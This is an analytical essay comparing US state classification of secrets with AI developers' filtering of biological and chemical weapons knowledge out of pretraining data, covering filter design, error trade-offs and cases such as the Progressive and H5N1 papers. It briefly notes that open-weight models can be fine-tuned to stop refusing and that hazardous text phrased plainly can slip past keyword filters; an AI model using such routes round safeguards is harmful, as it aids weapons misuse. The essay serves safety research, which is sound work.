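# Lessons from state secrecy for filtering hazardous knowledge out of AI training data

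## How states classify information and how developers filter training data

Data filtering is the removal of chosen material from the text an AI model learns from. Developers of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, use it to remove spam and duplicate pages. Some also remove text that could help a person build a biological or chemical weapon, reasoning that a model cannot pass on what it never learned. Concern about this risk has grown as models have become more capable in science. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

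A developer who wants to remove hazardous text from training data must first decide which text is hazardous. Governments have faced a version of that problem since the first nuclear weapons, about eighty years ago. They address it through classification, an official's formal decision that people without clearance may not have a given piece of information. The United States publishes its rules for making that decision, so outsiders can follow the procedure step by step.

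### Classification in the United States

The classification rules are set out in *Executive Order 13526* (2009), a directive from President Barack Obama to federal agencies. The Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives, oversees how agencies apply it. Presidents have issued such orders since Harry Truman did so in 1951, and according to the Department of Justice's guide to the Freedom of Information Act, the Trump and Biden administrations both kept Obama's text. It is still in force. The oversight office's director, Michael Thomas, cited it as the source of the classification rules in August 2026, in *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), and no replacement had appeared by early December.

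An official may classify information only if four conditions hold. The official must have written authority to classify, either from the president or through a short chain of delegation. The government must own the information, control it or have been involved in producing it. The information must belong to one of eight subject categories, among them military plans, intelligence sources, scientific matters that bear on national security, and the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction. Finally, under the harm test, the official must judge that unauthorized disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security, and must be able to identify or describe the damage.

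Damage here means harm to the national defense or foreign relations, and nobody has to prove that it would occur. The Department of Justice explains that when citizens sue for the release of documents, courts accept that any forecast of harm is somewhat speculative and ask whether it is reasonable.

The classification level depends on the severity of the expected damage. *Confidential* is for information whose disclosure could cause damage, *Secret* for serious damage, and *Top Secret* for exceptionally grave damage. The order does not explain how to tell these degrees apart, but under its rules an official in significant doubt about whether to classify information should leave it unclassified, and an official in doubt between two levels should choose the lower. The official also records the reason for the secrecy and the date it will end. Whoever issues a document must show which portions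 are classified and which are not.

This first decision is called *original classification*, and it is rare. Far more often, somebody writes a new document that repeats, paraphrases or summarizes an existing secret and carries over the old marking. This is *derivative classification*, which requires training but no authority to classify. Lauren Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) gives the last government-wide counts, which are from 2017. That year there were 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones, or more than 800 derivative decisions for every original one. The oversight office has stopped publishing these totals because the agencies' data were poor and inconsistent, so the ratio is better read as an order of magnitude.

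People who mark documents derivatively work from either a source that is already marked or a *classification guide*, a written list of the facts that are secret on one subject, with the level and duration of classification for each. An official authorized to classify at the highest level in the guide must personally approve it. The Federation of American Scientists, a research organization, put the number of guides in use at more than two thousand in January 2010 and described them as the system's detailed operating instructions. Most people who apply secrecy rules look up the result of someone else's earlier judgment about harm rather than weighing harm themselves.

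To read a classified document, a person needs a clearance, a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a *need to know*. A clearance is an agency's favorable ruling on the person's eligibility. A need to know is an official's finding that the person requires that particular information for a lawful government task, so a Top Secret clearance does not give access to every Top Secret document. For information under exceptional threat, a few senior officials can also set up special access programs, which limit access to a small group and have tighter rules.

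Under the order, the original decision to classify information includes a date or event at which secrecy lapses, normally within ten years and at most twenty-five, with exceptions for human intelligence sources and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction. Records of permanent historical value lose their classification at twenty-five years, even if nobody has reviewed them, unless an agency head exempts them, for example because the information would help someone make weapons of mass destruction. Members of the public can ask for an earlier review and, if an agency refuses, appeal to a panel of senior officials from several departments. In August 2026, according to the Information Security Oversight Office, more than 1,200 appeals were waiting for that panel, over half of them because an agency had missed a deadline.

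Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, information about nuclear weapons is *Restricted Data*, which is secret from the moment it exists, no matter who thinks of it. Executive Order 13526 does not change that law, so the order's automatic release dates do not apply to Restricted Data.

### From raw text to a trained model

A language model begins as a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters or *weights*. During *pretraining*, the first main stage, the network is given a stretch of text and predicts the next token, which is a word or fragment of a word. The training software compares the prediction with the real text and adjusts the weights slightly. After enough repetitions, the weights hold a good deal of grammar and factual knowledge, including whatever chemistry and biology the text contained.

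The *pretraining corpus* is all the text a language model is first trained on. It is mostly web pages, along with computer code, books and scientific papers. The company Reflection trained its model Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Reading that much at an ordinary speed would take one person well over a hundred thousand years without sleep, so developers have to use software to choose what to leave out.

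After pretraining, developers can *fine-tune* a model by training it further on a smaller set of data, such as examples of following instructions or declining dangerous requests. Fine-tuning can also teach the model new facts. *Unlearning* is an attempt to change a trained model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge. Developers apply a *pretraining filter* before either step, to the pretraining text itself.

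Filtering training data matters more when a developer releases a model's weights. If the weights are *closed*, they stay on the developer's servers. Users send requests through a website or a programming interface, and the developer can screen both the requests and the answers. An *open-weight* model is one that anybody can download, run and retrain. The developer can't screen how it is used, and a user can fine-tune it to stop refusing requests. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), the nonprofit research laboratory EleutherAI argued for these reasons that the first step should be to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights. It trained filtered models to test how hard it is to put the knowledge back.

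### How a two-stage filter works

EleutherAI also described its filter in detail, and its design serves here as an example of how such filters work. In the first stage, a program searches every document for about 6,000 terms that seldom occur outside the subject being filtered. Documents with at most one listed term go straight into the corpus, as about 90 percent of more than 400 million documents did. A one-stage filter deletes the rest, while a two-stage filter passes them to the second stage.

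The second stage is a *filter classifier*, a small language model that reads a document and returns a score between 0 and 1, which can be read as an estimate of how likely the document is to be hazardous. It learns from examples that someone has already sorted. EleutherAI used scientific papers from an existing collection, some labelled hazardous and some on general biology, and added synthetic text from a larger model. The papers labelled hazardous contained *proxy knowledge*, less dangerous material that researchers test in place of truly hazardous material.

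Developers split the filtering between a word search and a slower classifier to save money. The word search takes almost no computation, and the classifier has to read only about a tenth of the documents. EleutherAI's whole filtering procedure added less than one percent to the project's computation.

Someone must then choose a threshold. The filter deletes every document whose score reaches it and keeps the others. A *false positive* is a harmless document that the filter deletes, and a *false negative* is a hazardous one that it keeps. Lowering the threshold produces more of the former and fewer of the latter. Suppose, to put invented numbers on it, that a filter classifier scores a million documents, of which 1,000 are hazardous:

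| Threshold | Hazardous documents deleted | Hazardous documents kept (false negatives) | Harmless documents deleted (false positives) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 980 | 20 | 49,950 |
| 0.5 | 900 | 100 | 9,990 |
| 0.9 | 600 | 400 | 999 |

At a threshold of 0.5, this filter classifier wrongly deletes only one in a hundred harmless documents. But about eleven of every twelve documents it deletes are harmless, because harmless documents outnumbered hazardous ones 999 to 1 in the original data. Changing the threshold would only trade wrongly deleted harmless documents for missed hazardous ones, while a better classifier would reduce both errors. The right threshold depends on how much harm a missed document could do and how much useful science the deletions would remove, and the classifier's score measures neither.

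Two-stage filtering also makes the errors unequal in another way, because the second stage examines only the documents that the first stage flags. A harmless document that contains too many listed terms gets a second examination, but a hazardous document that avoids the list enters the corpus without a score, so no threshold in the second stage can catch it. Text that discusses the subject in plain words, or in a language the list does not cover, could get through this way. Longer lists help, but they send more documents to the filter classifier.

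### What developers have disclosed

OpenAI is among the developers that say they remove hazardous material from training data. *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?* (Goldman, 2025) quotes the documentation for the open-weight model OpenAI released that year. OpenAI wrote that it had filtered the pretraining data for harmful content, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge," and had reused the filters for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material from GPT-4o, an earlier closed model. The quoted documentation does not specify which material counted as hazardous or how much was removed.

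The *Beam Model Technical Report*, which accompanied Reflection's open-weight model in November 2026, also mentions filtering for "harmful content", but the steps it lists are narrower than that phrase suggests. Reflection removed duplicate passages, personal data and sexual material, and left "tailored proactive detection for individual harms" to future training. The list does not mention weapons, so the general phrase is not evidence that Beam's corpus went through a filter like OpenAI's.

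In August 2025 EleutherAI complained that no company reporting such filters had described its method, said how much data it removed or measured precisely how the filtering affected the model's abilities. Its executive director, Stella Biderman, told Goldman that companies keep quiet about pretraining for competitive reasons and because they fear copyright suits. She said OpenAI and Anthropic could certainly filter in this way, "and who knows if they do it." EleutherAI could be open more easily because it studied proxy knowledge and its lists revealed little. A company with a working list of truly dangerous topics has another reason to keep quiet. Still, outsiders need to know at least the amount removed and the error rates to tell a strict filter from a nominal one.

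### One document in both systems

A microbiologist at a military laboratory, who has a clearance but no authority to classify anything originally, might write a twelve-page report on a field sensor for airborne pathogens. Under the sensor program's classification guide, the program's existence is unclassified, but the conditions under which the sensor fails are Secret for twenty years. Two pages of her report describe such failures, so she moves them into a separate addendum to let the rest circulate. She marks the addendum Secret and adds her name, the guide's title and the date the secrecy ends. This process, called derivative classification, might take her a few minutes.

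One of her results is not covered by the classification guide. It is a weakness that the program's managers did not know about, and she suspects it should be secret. She has no authority to classify it, so she protects the page as if it were classified and sends it to the agency responsible for the subject, which has thirty days to decide. An official there with original classification authority concludes that an adversary could exploit the weakness, judges the likely damage serious, and classifies the finding as Secret for ten years. The agency adds the finding to its guide, and anyone who later writes about the weakness will copy the marking. A cleared colleague who thinks the official is mistaken can challenge the decision and, if the agency upholds it, appeal to the interagency panel.

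The laboratory publishes the unclassified pages on its website. Some months later, an AI developer's software copies them into a new corpus, along with several hundred million other documents. The first stage of the filter finds seven listed terms in the report, most of them in a passage on the pathogens that the sensor is meant to detect. It sends the report to a classifier, which gives it a score of 0.62. The developer set the threshold at 0.5, so the software deletes the pages. At a threshold of 0.7, it would have kept them. No one at the company has read the pages, and the microbiologist does not hear about the deletion. A trade magazine's summary of the same report contains only one listed term, so the first stage adds it to the corpus without sending it to the classifier.

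## How far the comparison between state secrets and filtered data holds

The agency and the AI developer that handled the microbiologist's report sorted it in similar ways. That resemblance suggests an argument from analogy, which runs as follows:

1. Officials and developers both sort documents by the harm they might do, without knowing how great that harm would be.
2. Both therefore make the same two kinds of error. They withhold harmless material, and they let hazardous material through.
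3. In both systems, people who let hazardous material through get more blame than people who withhold harmless material.
4. Data filtering will therefore tend to fail in the ways that classification has failed.

Lessons from state secrecy apply to data filtering only if the causes of failure are the same. If officials keep too much secret for a particular reason, we should expect developers to remove too much text only where that reason also applies to them. A difference between the two systems matters when it eliminates the cause of a known failure.

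### Testing the premises

Both systems sort information by expected harm, but a filter classifier only applies a judgment about harm that a person made earlier, when writing the definition or choosing the examples. Making that judgment resembles original classification, and scoring the corpus resembles derivative classification. Developers also lack a settled standard for judging harm. *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark for deciding which biology questions a model should refuse, identifies the lack of a definition of "hazardous" information as a major obstacle to safeguards that don't block useful science.

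Any imperfect sorting method, including spam filters and medical tests, makes both kinds of error, so finding them in both state secrecy and data filtering does little to support the comparison. The argument depends much more on the claim about blame, for which there is good evidence in the case of officials. The Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, says the causes of overclassification include fear of repercussions for failing to protect sensitive information and a lack of accountability for improper secrecy.

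The evidence is weaker for developers. EleutherAI designed its filters to remove too much rather than too little, and the strict version deleted 8.42 percent of the pretraining documents. But EleutherAI was testing a safeguard and had no product to sell. A company that deletes too much biology makes its model worse at biology, and its customers may notice. Officials seldom face a comparable consequence for keeping a needless secret. Commercial pressure could even push a company to filter too lightly, so the third premise is plausible for developers but unproven.

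### Secret facts and public text

Secrecy is most useful when an adversary cannot get the information elsewhere. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) gives an example from 1940, when physicists began withholding papers that might help Germany build an atomic bomb. One of these papers reported that graphite would work well as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. Keeping this secret was valuable because German scientists had made similar measurements and got them wrong. They turned to heavy water instead, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity.

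A pretraining filter rarely protects secret information. It mostly deletes copies of pages that stay on the public web. The developer withholds a model's ability to explain the material and apply it to a user's problem. This protection weakens when the model can search. EleutherAI's filtered models did well on questions when they were also given a scientific abstract that contained the answer. EleutherAI also pointed out that a person with the same search tool could look the material up directly, so the model would add little.

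Text filtered out of training data is still public, so a correct deletion achieves less than a well-kept secret does, and a mistaken deletion does less harm than mistaken secrecy. Anyone can still read the microbiologist's deleted pages on her laboratory's website, whereas almost nobody can read her Secret addendum.

State secrets are usually unpublished and filtered data is usually public, but there are exceptions to both. The law on Restricted Data can cover a new combination of published facts, and some hazardous training data does not exist yet. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* proposes rules for newly created data that could give biological AI models dangerous abilities. Scientists could withhold such data before anyone published it, much as the physicists did with the graphite measurement.

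### Readers and learners

Classification keeps information from most people but gives it to those who need it for their work. Filtering pretraining data withholds information from every user of the model, so a vaccine researcher and a would-be poisoner face the same gaps.

A model also learns differently from a person who reads a file. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that the early language model GPT-2 picked up basic French from scattered French phrases in English documents. If models can learn from fragments, a filter that sorts whole documents must either delete an otherwise harmless article or keep the hazardous sentence in it. Rathi and Radford instead filtered individual tokens, much as officials mark the classified portions of a report. Using medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge, they found that this suppressed medical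 ability as much as document filtering did, with less damage to ability in biology.

A single missed page may also matter less in filtering than in state secrecy. One leaked page can reveal a whole secret, but one page may have little effect on a model trained on several hundred million. Rathi and Radford caution that efficient learners might need only a few mislabelled examples to learn what the filter was meant to remove. But they also found that a poor filter classifier could still work well if they lowered its threshold and used enough computation in pretraining.

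### Many officials and one program

Two officials can read the same classification guide and mark the same fact differently. A filter classifier gives identical text the same score, which removes one source of inconsistency. But if its training examples were badly chosen, it repeats the resulting error across the corpus. An official's bad habit affects only the documents that official handles, and a colleague may notice it.

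This difference is shrinking. According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, government pilot projects that use language models to help review documents for declassification have shown promising results. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency responsible for the US nuclear stockpile, has also worked with Anthropic on a program that separates harmful prompts about nuclear matters from benign ones. The agency could not share classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' data, so Anthropic wrote hundreds of artificial prompts and the agency checked whether the program had scored them correctly. The program screens users' prompts, not pretraining data, but the same method would suit a pretraining filter because an agency could check the filter's decisions without revealing the secrets behind its own.

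### Which mistakes can be undone

After a leak, an agency can change its plans and prosecute the person responsible, but it cannot make readers forget what they read. The developer of a closed model can do more if hazardous text gets through the filter, because it can withdraw the model and train another, at considerable expense. The only information it cannot take back is in the answers users have already received.

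Releasing a model's weights removes that option, because copies remain on other people's computers. An open-weight release resembles a leak in this respect, and gives a developer the same reason for caution as an official. Fine-tuning can also restore some of what a filter removed, so even a correct deletion may protect an open-weight model only temporarily.

In both state secrecy and data filtering, withholding too much is easier to correct than releasing too much. An agency can declassify a document, and a developer can supply missing science through further training or a search tool. But someone must first notice the mistake, and developers' greatest advantage over agencies is that they can do this more easily.

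### Measuring what filtering does

A developer can roughly test whether filtering was worthwhile by training the same model twice, once with the hazardous data and once without it. A government can't test a secret this way, because it would need a second, identical country that had published the secret.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, did this at Anthropic. They trained pairs of models, one on unfiltered text and the other on text from which a filter had removed material about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Both models in a pair received the same number of documents, so the filtered one did not simply have less to learn from. On a multiple-choice test of proxy knowledge, where guessing scores 25 percent, filtering lowered accuracy from 33.7 to 30.8 percent. The filter had thus removed a third of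 the model's margin over chance:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

Tests of general knowledge, prose and code showed no significant drop. But the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above guessing, so the result is weak evidence about more capable models.

A failed filter from the same project is better evidence for paired training. Chen and colleagues first tested several filter classifiers on artificial documents whose labels they knew. The best was a large model that followed written instructions. Its F1 score, which accounts for both kinds of error, was 0.96 out of a possible 1. But when they used it as a second step after a classifier that needed less compute, the model trained on the filtered data did slightly better on the hazardous questions than a model trained on unfiltered data. They could not have discovered this failure from the classifier's F1 score. They suspect that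 the artificial documents differed too much from real ones.

Governments have to rely on something like those grades. In *Archive Audit Suggests Overclassification is Rampant*, the Federation of American Scientists reported on an audit of decisions to keep records classified. Trained officials with the latest guides were clearly right only 64 percent of the time. The auditors could check the decisions against the rules, but this could not show how much damage the secrecy had prevented.

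Developers can also repeat the experiment with models of different sizes and look for a trend. Rathi and Radford trained models from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and found that filtering was more effective on larger models. After token filtering, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computation. After document filtering, it did only as well as one trained with about one-thirtieth. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams and showed no noticeable loss on tests of biology and other subjects.

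These experiments measure what a model can answer, which is only indirect evidence of the harm a person could do with it. The scores can also mislead. EleutherAI found that always choosing the longest option scored 46 percent on the standard test of biological proxy knowledge, so it also used versions that were harder to guess. If filtering damages a model's knowledge of a harmless subject, the damage will go unnoticed unless someone tests that subject. EleutherAI's Biderman told Fortune (2025) that such work is rare in public research because it takes so much money and time. To save both, a company would probably train its smaller models in pairs and extrapolate to the largest. The resulting evidence would still be far better than any government has about its secrets.

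### Who has compared AI with secret research

Most writers who have applied nuclear history to AI were concerned with problems other than data filtering. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 such works, which covered the early control of a new technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and domestic safety rules. The value of secrecy was disputed. Katja Grace judged that the physicist Leo Szilard's campaign to keep fission research secret had limited or ambiguous success. Toby Ord took Soviet spying on the Manhattan Project as a warning that AI laboratories could not count on keeping their key ideas secret. Zaidi and Dafoe argued that secrecy can damage deliberation inside an organization and the trust that cooperation requires.

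Other writers use secrecy law as a precedent for restricting AI research itself. Mark and Scher propose the Atomic Energy Act as a model for classifying dangerous findings about AI, although they expect free-speech law to be a serious obstacle. They also note that secrecy would be harder to enforce for AI than for nuclear weapons, because developing AI takes far less specialized material. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, cites the same act and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, under which the US government can keep private inventions secret. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) also draws on both acts. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, ask how developers and governments could protect "algorithmic secrets", the unpublished methods behind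 advanced models. All four works concern knowledge of how to build AI, whereas a pretraining filter controls what a model learns about other subjects.

In *AI “Born Secret”?*, Zhang and Henderson discuss a case closer to filtering. They argue that an open-weight model could itself be Restricted Data if people can retrieve nuclear-weapons information from its weights. If a model is closed and its developer can block such answers, perhaps only its outputs would count as Restricted Data. Their analysis gives developers a legal reason to filter nuclear text, but they doubt that restricting information is the right tool. Long before language models, a journalist and a student each worked out weapon designs from public sources.

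*Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (2019) treats nuclear physics as the leading case of knowledge whose consequences may justify restricting it, and considers machine learning in the same terms. But *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) warns that fields differ widely, so disclosure norms that suit one may not suit AI. Hatz accepts such differences but still finds the comparison useful, partly because there is something to learn even from a policy that would fail in the new setting. It is reasonable to treat the record of classification this way, as a source of predictions that evidence from AI could overturn.

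### Lessons to test

The table gives those predictions. They are hypotheses, and the ratings follow from the differences described above.

| Lesson from state secrecy | Expected to carry over | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A vague standard of harm leads people to withhold harmless material | Strongly | Developers have no agreed definition of hazardous text either |
| Harmless pieces can combine into something sensitive | Strongly | Models learn from fragments in many documents |
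| A release is permanent | Strongly for open-weight models, weakly for closed ones | Downloaded copies stay in circulation, but a developer can replace a closed model |
| Excessive withholding persists because nobody pays for it | Weakly | It can make a commercial model worse, and developers can test for the damage |
| People mark the same fact differently | Weakly | One program scores identical text identically, though wording and companies' definitions vary |
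| Secrets outlast the reasons for them | Weakly | Each new model is an occasion for review, though developers may reuse old filters |
| Withholding a document keeps its facts from outsiders | Not at all for published text | People can still find the original |
| Nobody can measure what withholding achieves | Not at all | Developers can train models with and without the filtered data |

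## Which knowledge is dangerous enough to withhold

AI developers have no agreed definition of hazardous text, and the US government has likewise never relied on a single definition of a secret. Since 1945 its officials and advisers have used three tests, which can lead to different decisions about the same document. Under a *categorical test*, they withhold everything in a field without weighing each item. Under a *damage test*, such as the one in Executive Order 13526, they withhold an item only if they can describe the damage its release could reasonably be expected to cause. Under a *marginal test*, they withhold only information that would add substantially to what an adversary already has or could easily get.

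A formula helps to locate the disagreement. Let D be the harm an attack would do, p₀ the probability of the attack if the information stays secret, p₁ its probability after release, and B the benefit of release. Release does more harm than good when

(p₁ − p₀) × D > B

A legislature that adopts a categorical test weighs the harm of release against its benefit once, for a whole field. An official who applies the damage test must be able to describe the damage and must reasonably expect release to cause it, but the executive order does not require an estimate of the benefit or of how much release would raise the probability of damage. Under the marginal test, the size of that increase determines whether to withhold the information.

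### Secret by category

Restricted Data is the clearest product of the categorical test. Arvin Quist traces it to the months after Hiroshima in *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act*. Senator Brien McMahon's first draft of the act, in December 1945, would have restricted technical information about atomic energy but left basic science free. Legislators struggled to separate the two, and news of Soviet spying in early 1946 strengthened the case for strict control. The act that passed that August covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material to generate power.

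Such information is *born secret*, meaning that it is secret even if no official has judged it dangerous or knows that it exists. An amateur who works out a weapon design may not tell anyone who lacks a clearance. In March 1950 the Atomic Energy Commission, the agency then in charge, asked *Scientific American* to cut parts of an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine deleted several sentences and destroyed 3,000 copies it had already printed.

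The argument for such a rule is that a discovery could be dangerous before any official has had time to understand it. The disadvantage is that researchers cannot easily tell what they are free to publish. In *Security Classification of Information*, Quist describes a proposal from the commission's early years to issue detailed catalogues of unrestricted nuclear data, so that scientists could stop worrying that every finding might break the law.

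Until 1954 the commission could declassify Restricted Data only if publication would not adversely affect the country's defense and security. Congress then loosened the rule to allow the release of anything that posed no "undue risk", which left more room for judgment. The Department of Energy, which now administers the category, went further in 1998 with regulations listing fourteen areas of information that officials should presume open and six they should presume secret. So officials ended up judging risk even under the strictest categorical law, and the category only determines how information is treated if nobody makes a judgment.

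### Damage that an official can describe

Most other secrets have to pass the damage test. In practice, officials also weigh the damage against the benefit of leaving the information open, according to Quist's *Information-Disclosure Risks and Benefits*. Quist wrote under an earlier executive order, which had a similar standard but did not mention this comparison. Only harm to national security counts against disclosure, but the benefits can include scientific progress, commerce and public debate.

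Quist also thinks that an official who can give only a vague reason for secrecy should probably leave the information unclassified. The damage test is attractive mainly because it produces a reason that others can check, whereas a categorical rule establishes only that the document belongs to the field.

The damage test is weak because an imaginative official can connect almost anything with defense. A federal appeals court considered this problem in a 1945 spy case, *United States v. Heine*. The defendant had sent Germany reports on the American aircraft industry that he compiled from magazines, technical catalogues, conversations and exhibits at the New York World's Fair, according to the House Committee on Government Operations in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980). The court observed that in modern war even crop yields and medical school curricula bear on national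 defense. It refused to read the Espionage Act that broadly, and noted that anyone willing to take the trouble could lawfully have collected the same facts.

### What an adversary could get anyway

An adversary can also discover scientific facts that nobody has published. The physicist Louis Ridenour explained this to a Senate committee in 1946, as quoted in Quist's *Subjective and Objective Secrets*. He said that nobody could find out a number he had thought of and told no one, but other scientists could work out how much uranium-235 a bomb needs even if he refused to tell them. Quist calls the number a *subjective secret* and the amount of uranium an *objective secret*. Classification can keep a subjective secret from an adversary entirely, but an adversary can still obtain an objective one by doing the research. Nearly everything that a biology filter removes is objective in this sense.

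Quist knew of only one official figure for how much work a fact must take to discover before secrecy is justified. In August 1945 the government published the Smyth Report, a general account of the bomb project. One of the project's rules allowed the report to include a fact if fifteen competent scientists, no more than five of them senior, could discover it in a well-equipped college laboratory within a year. Secrecy was therefore not worthwhile for anything that would take an adversary less than fifteen scientist-years to discover. The figure assumes that the scientists already understand the principle and need only make fairly straightforward measurements.

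Knowing which approach works can save much of the effort of developing a weapon. Quist cites an estimate that one type of American warhead cost about $10 million to develop, and that an adversary who knew the successful approach could have developed it for about $2 million. The saving depends on who the adversary is. Publishing American methods of enriching uranium would probably have taught the Soviet Union little, but could have greatly helped countries that had not yet built a bomb.

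Officials can also worry too much about giving an adversary a small advantage. Quist repeats a story about a security officer who reprimanded a scientist for mentioning a secret physical constant in public. The scientist pointed out that the constant was in the Smyth Report. The officer replied that the report gave it in pounds per square inch, and asked why the scientist should make things easier for the Russians by giving it in kilograms per square centimeter.

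In 1982 a panel under Dale Corson, a nuclear physicist and former president of Cornell University, applied marginal reasoning to academic science. Its report, the National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), recommended leaving university research unrestricted unless it involved a technology that met four criteria at once:

1. The technology is developing rapidly, and the time from basic science to application is short.
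2. It has identifiable, direct military applications, or it has both civilian and military uses and involves production techniques.
3. Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
4. The United States is the only source of information about it, or the other possible sources are friendly countries that protect it equally well.

Few projects would meet all four criteria, and the panel concluded that most university research should be unrestricted. As the Federation of American Scientists recalled after Corson's death, the panel thought the country might gain more from "security by accomplishment", which meant staying ahead of rivals through open research instead of hiding results from them.

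President Ronald Reagan adopted a similar default in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189. The directive keeps the results of *fundamental research*, basic and applied work that scientists ordinarily publish, unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control, the agency funding the work must classify it. Apart from restrictions in existing statutes, the directive has no intermediate category for federally funded research that is unclassified but too sensitive to publish.

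### A magazine article on the hydrogen bomb

In February 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished an article for *The Progressive*, a magazine in Madison, Wisconsin, on how a hydrogen bomb works. An editor sent it to the Department of Energy to check its technical accuracy. Officials concluded that a significant part of it was Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those passages. The magazine declined, and the government sued. On March 26 Judge Robert Warren of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin forbade publication of the disputed material. His opinion in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979) touches on all three tests.

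Under the categorical test, the article was Restricted Data because it concerned the design of atomic weapons. The government argued that this was true even if parts of the article were Morland's own work.

Warren doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, because building a hydrogen bomb takes a large, sophisticated industry and a team of resourceful scientists. But he thought it might help a medium-sized nation build one faster by steering it away from some approaches that don't work. As an example, he recalled that French physicists in the late 1930s had overlooked a seemingly elementary feature of the nuclear chain reaction, and that no other physicist noticed for about a year.

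The hardest dispute was over the marginal test. The magazine's side said any diligent person could find the material in public sources. According to statements in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, the basic "secret" took up eleven lines of the manuscript, and an independent panel might well conclude that many competent scientists could derive it from open literature. Bethe, whose own article the Atomic Energy Commission had cut in 1950, swore for the government that the public literature did not reveal the design. Warren sided with Bethe, pointing out that only five countries had a hydrogen bomb some twenty-six years after the first American explosion. This was weak evidence that the information was hard to find, since Warren had just said that a bomb also requires an industry few countries have.

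Warren finally relied on the severity of the possible harm. Wrongly stopping the article would infringe the freedom of the press, but a later court could correct that error, whereas wrongly allowing it "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all." He called this difference the "disparity of risk". In the notation above, he let an enormous D make up for an uncertain p₁ − p₀. This reasoning has no obvious limit, because almost any fact about nuclear physics has some remote connection to a catastrophe.

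The injunction lasted about six months. Middle Tennessee State University's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)* recounts that other newspapers published the information, the government gave up, and *The Progressive* printed the article in November 1979. No higher court reviewed Warren's reasoning. The House committee asked why the government had authenticated Morland's work by trying to suppress it. Secretary of Defense Harold Brown had stated in a public affidavit that the article was generally correct about the basic principles, so a foreign weapons designer who read the affidavit could trust the article more. The Department of Energy nevertheless told the committee that the act had been effective, because the court had enforced it.

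### Two papers on bird flu

During the *Progressive* case, the Federation of American Scientists warned Warren that similar disputes could arise over other technologies, including recombinant DNA. One arose in 2011 over H5N1, an influenza virus that mainly infects birds. It had killed more than half of the several hundred people with confirmed infections, but it did not spread easily from person to person. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's at the University of Wisconsin–Madison each made a modified virus that could pass through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. The US National Institutes of Health had funded both groups. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

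The government referred the manuscripts to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals print the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The board was applying a damage test, since its members could describe the harm they feared, a pandemic, and thought the details could plausibly lead to one. They also wanted the government to find a way to give the full papers to researchers and health officials who needed them.

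No such system existed, and export-control and freedom-of-information laws made one hard to create. In February 2012, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favored publishing both papers in full after a delay. The board met again at the end of March, read revised manuscripts and heard new evidence. It then voted to recommend full publication of both papers, unanimously for Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

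The board changed its mind for largely marginal reasons. It now judged that the papers would not immediately enable misuse, and that knowing the mutations could help health officials watch for dangerous strains in nature. Fouchier's revised paper also made clear that ferrets infected through the air had not died. Michael Osterholm, a board member who voted against Fouchier's paper, complained that the organizers had designed the meeting to produce the reversal. The experiments were the same in March as in December, but the board had revised its estimates of how likely the harm was and how much good publication would do.

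The Corson criteria would have left both papers open from the start. Fouchier worked in the Netherlands, so the United States was not the only source, and neither paper offered a rival army an obvious advantage. But Corson's panel was worried about the Soviet Union, and its criteria do not cover a lone terrorist. The board's request for redaction also did not fit Directive 189, which allowed the government only to classify the research or leave it open.

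### The test that filters use

AI developers mostly filter by category. EleutherAI took its definition of hazard from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, which Nathaniel Li and colleagues released in 2024. The benchmark has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security, 1,273 of them on biology. Specialists considered how someone might carry out an attack, then wrote questions about precursors to the knowledge an attacker would need, or about topics related to it. They tried to leave out facts that were themselves sensitive or under export control. EleutherAI says the datasets and tests cost more than $200,000 to make.

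The biology questions fall under six headings: dual-use virology, bioweapons and bioterrorism, reverse genetics and easy editing, enhanced potential pandemic pathogens, viral vector research, and expanding access. Some of these are plainly about weapons, but viral vectors are also a standard tool of gene therapy. One sample question is about mutations in H5N1 viruses that had spread through the air between mammals. The advisory board first wanted to keep that kind of detail out of print, then cleared it for publication.

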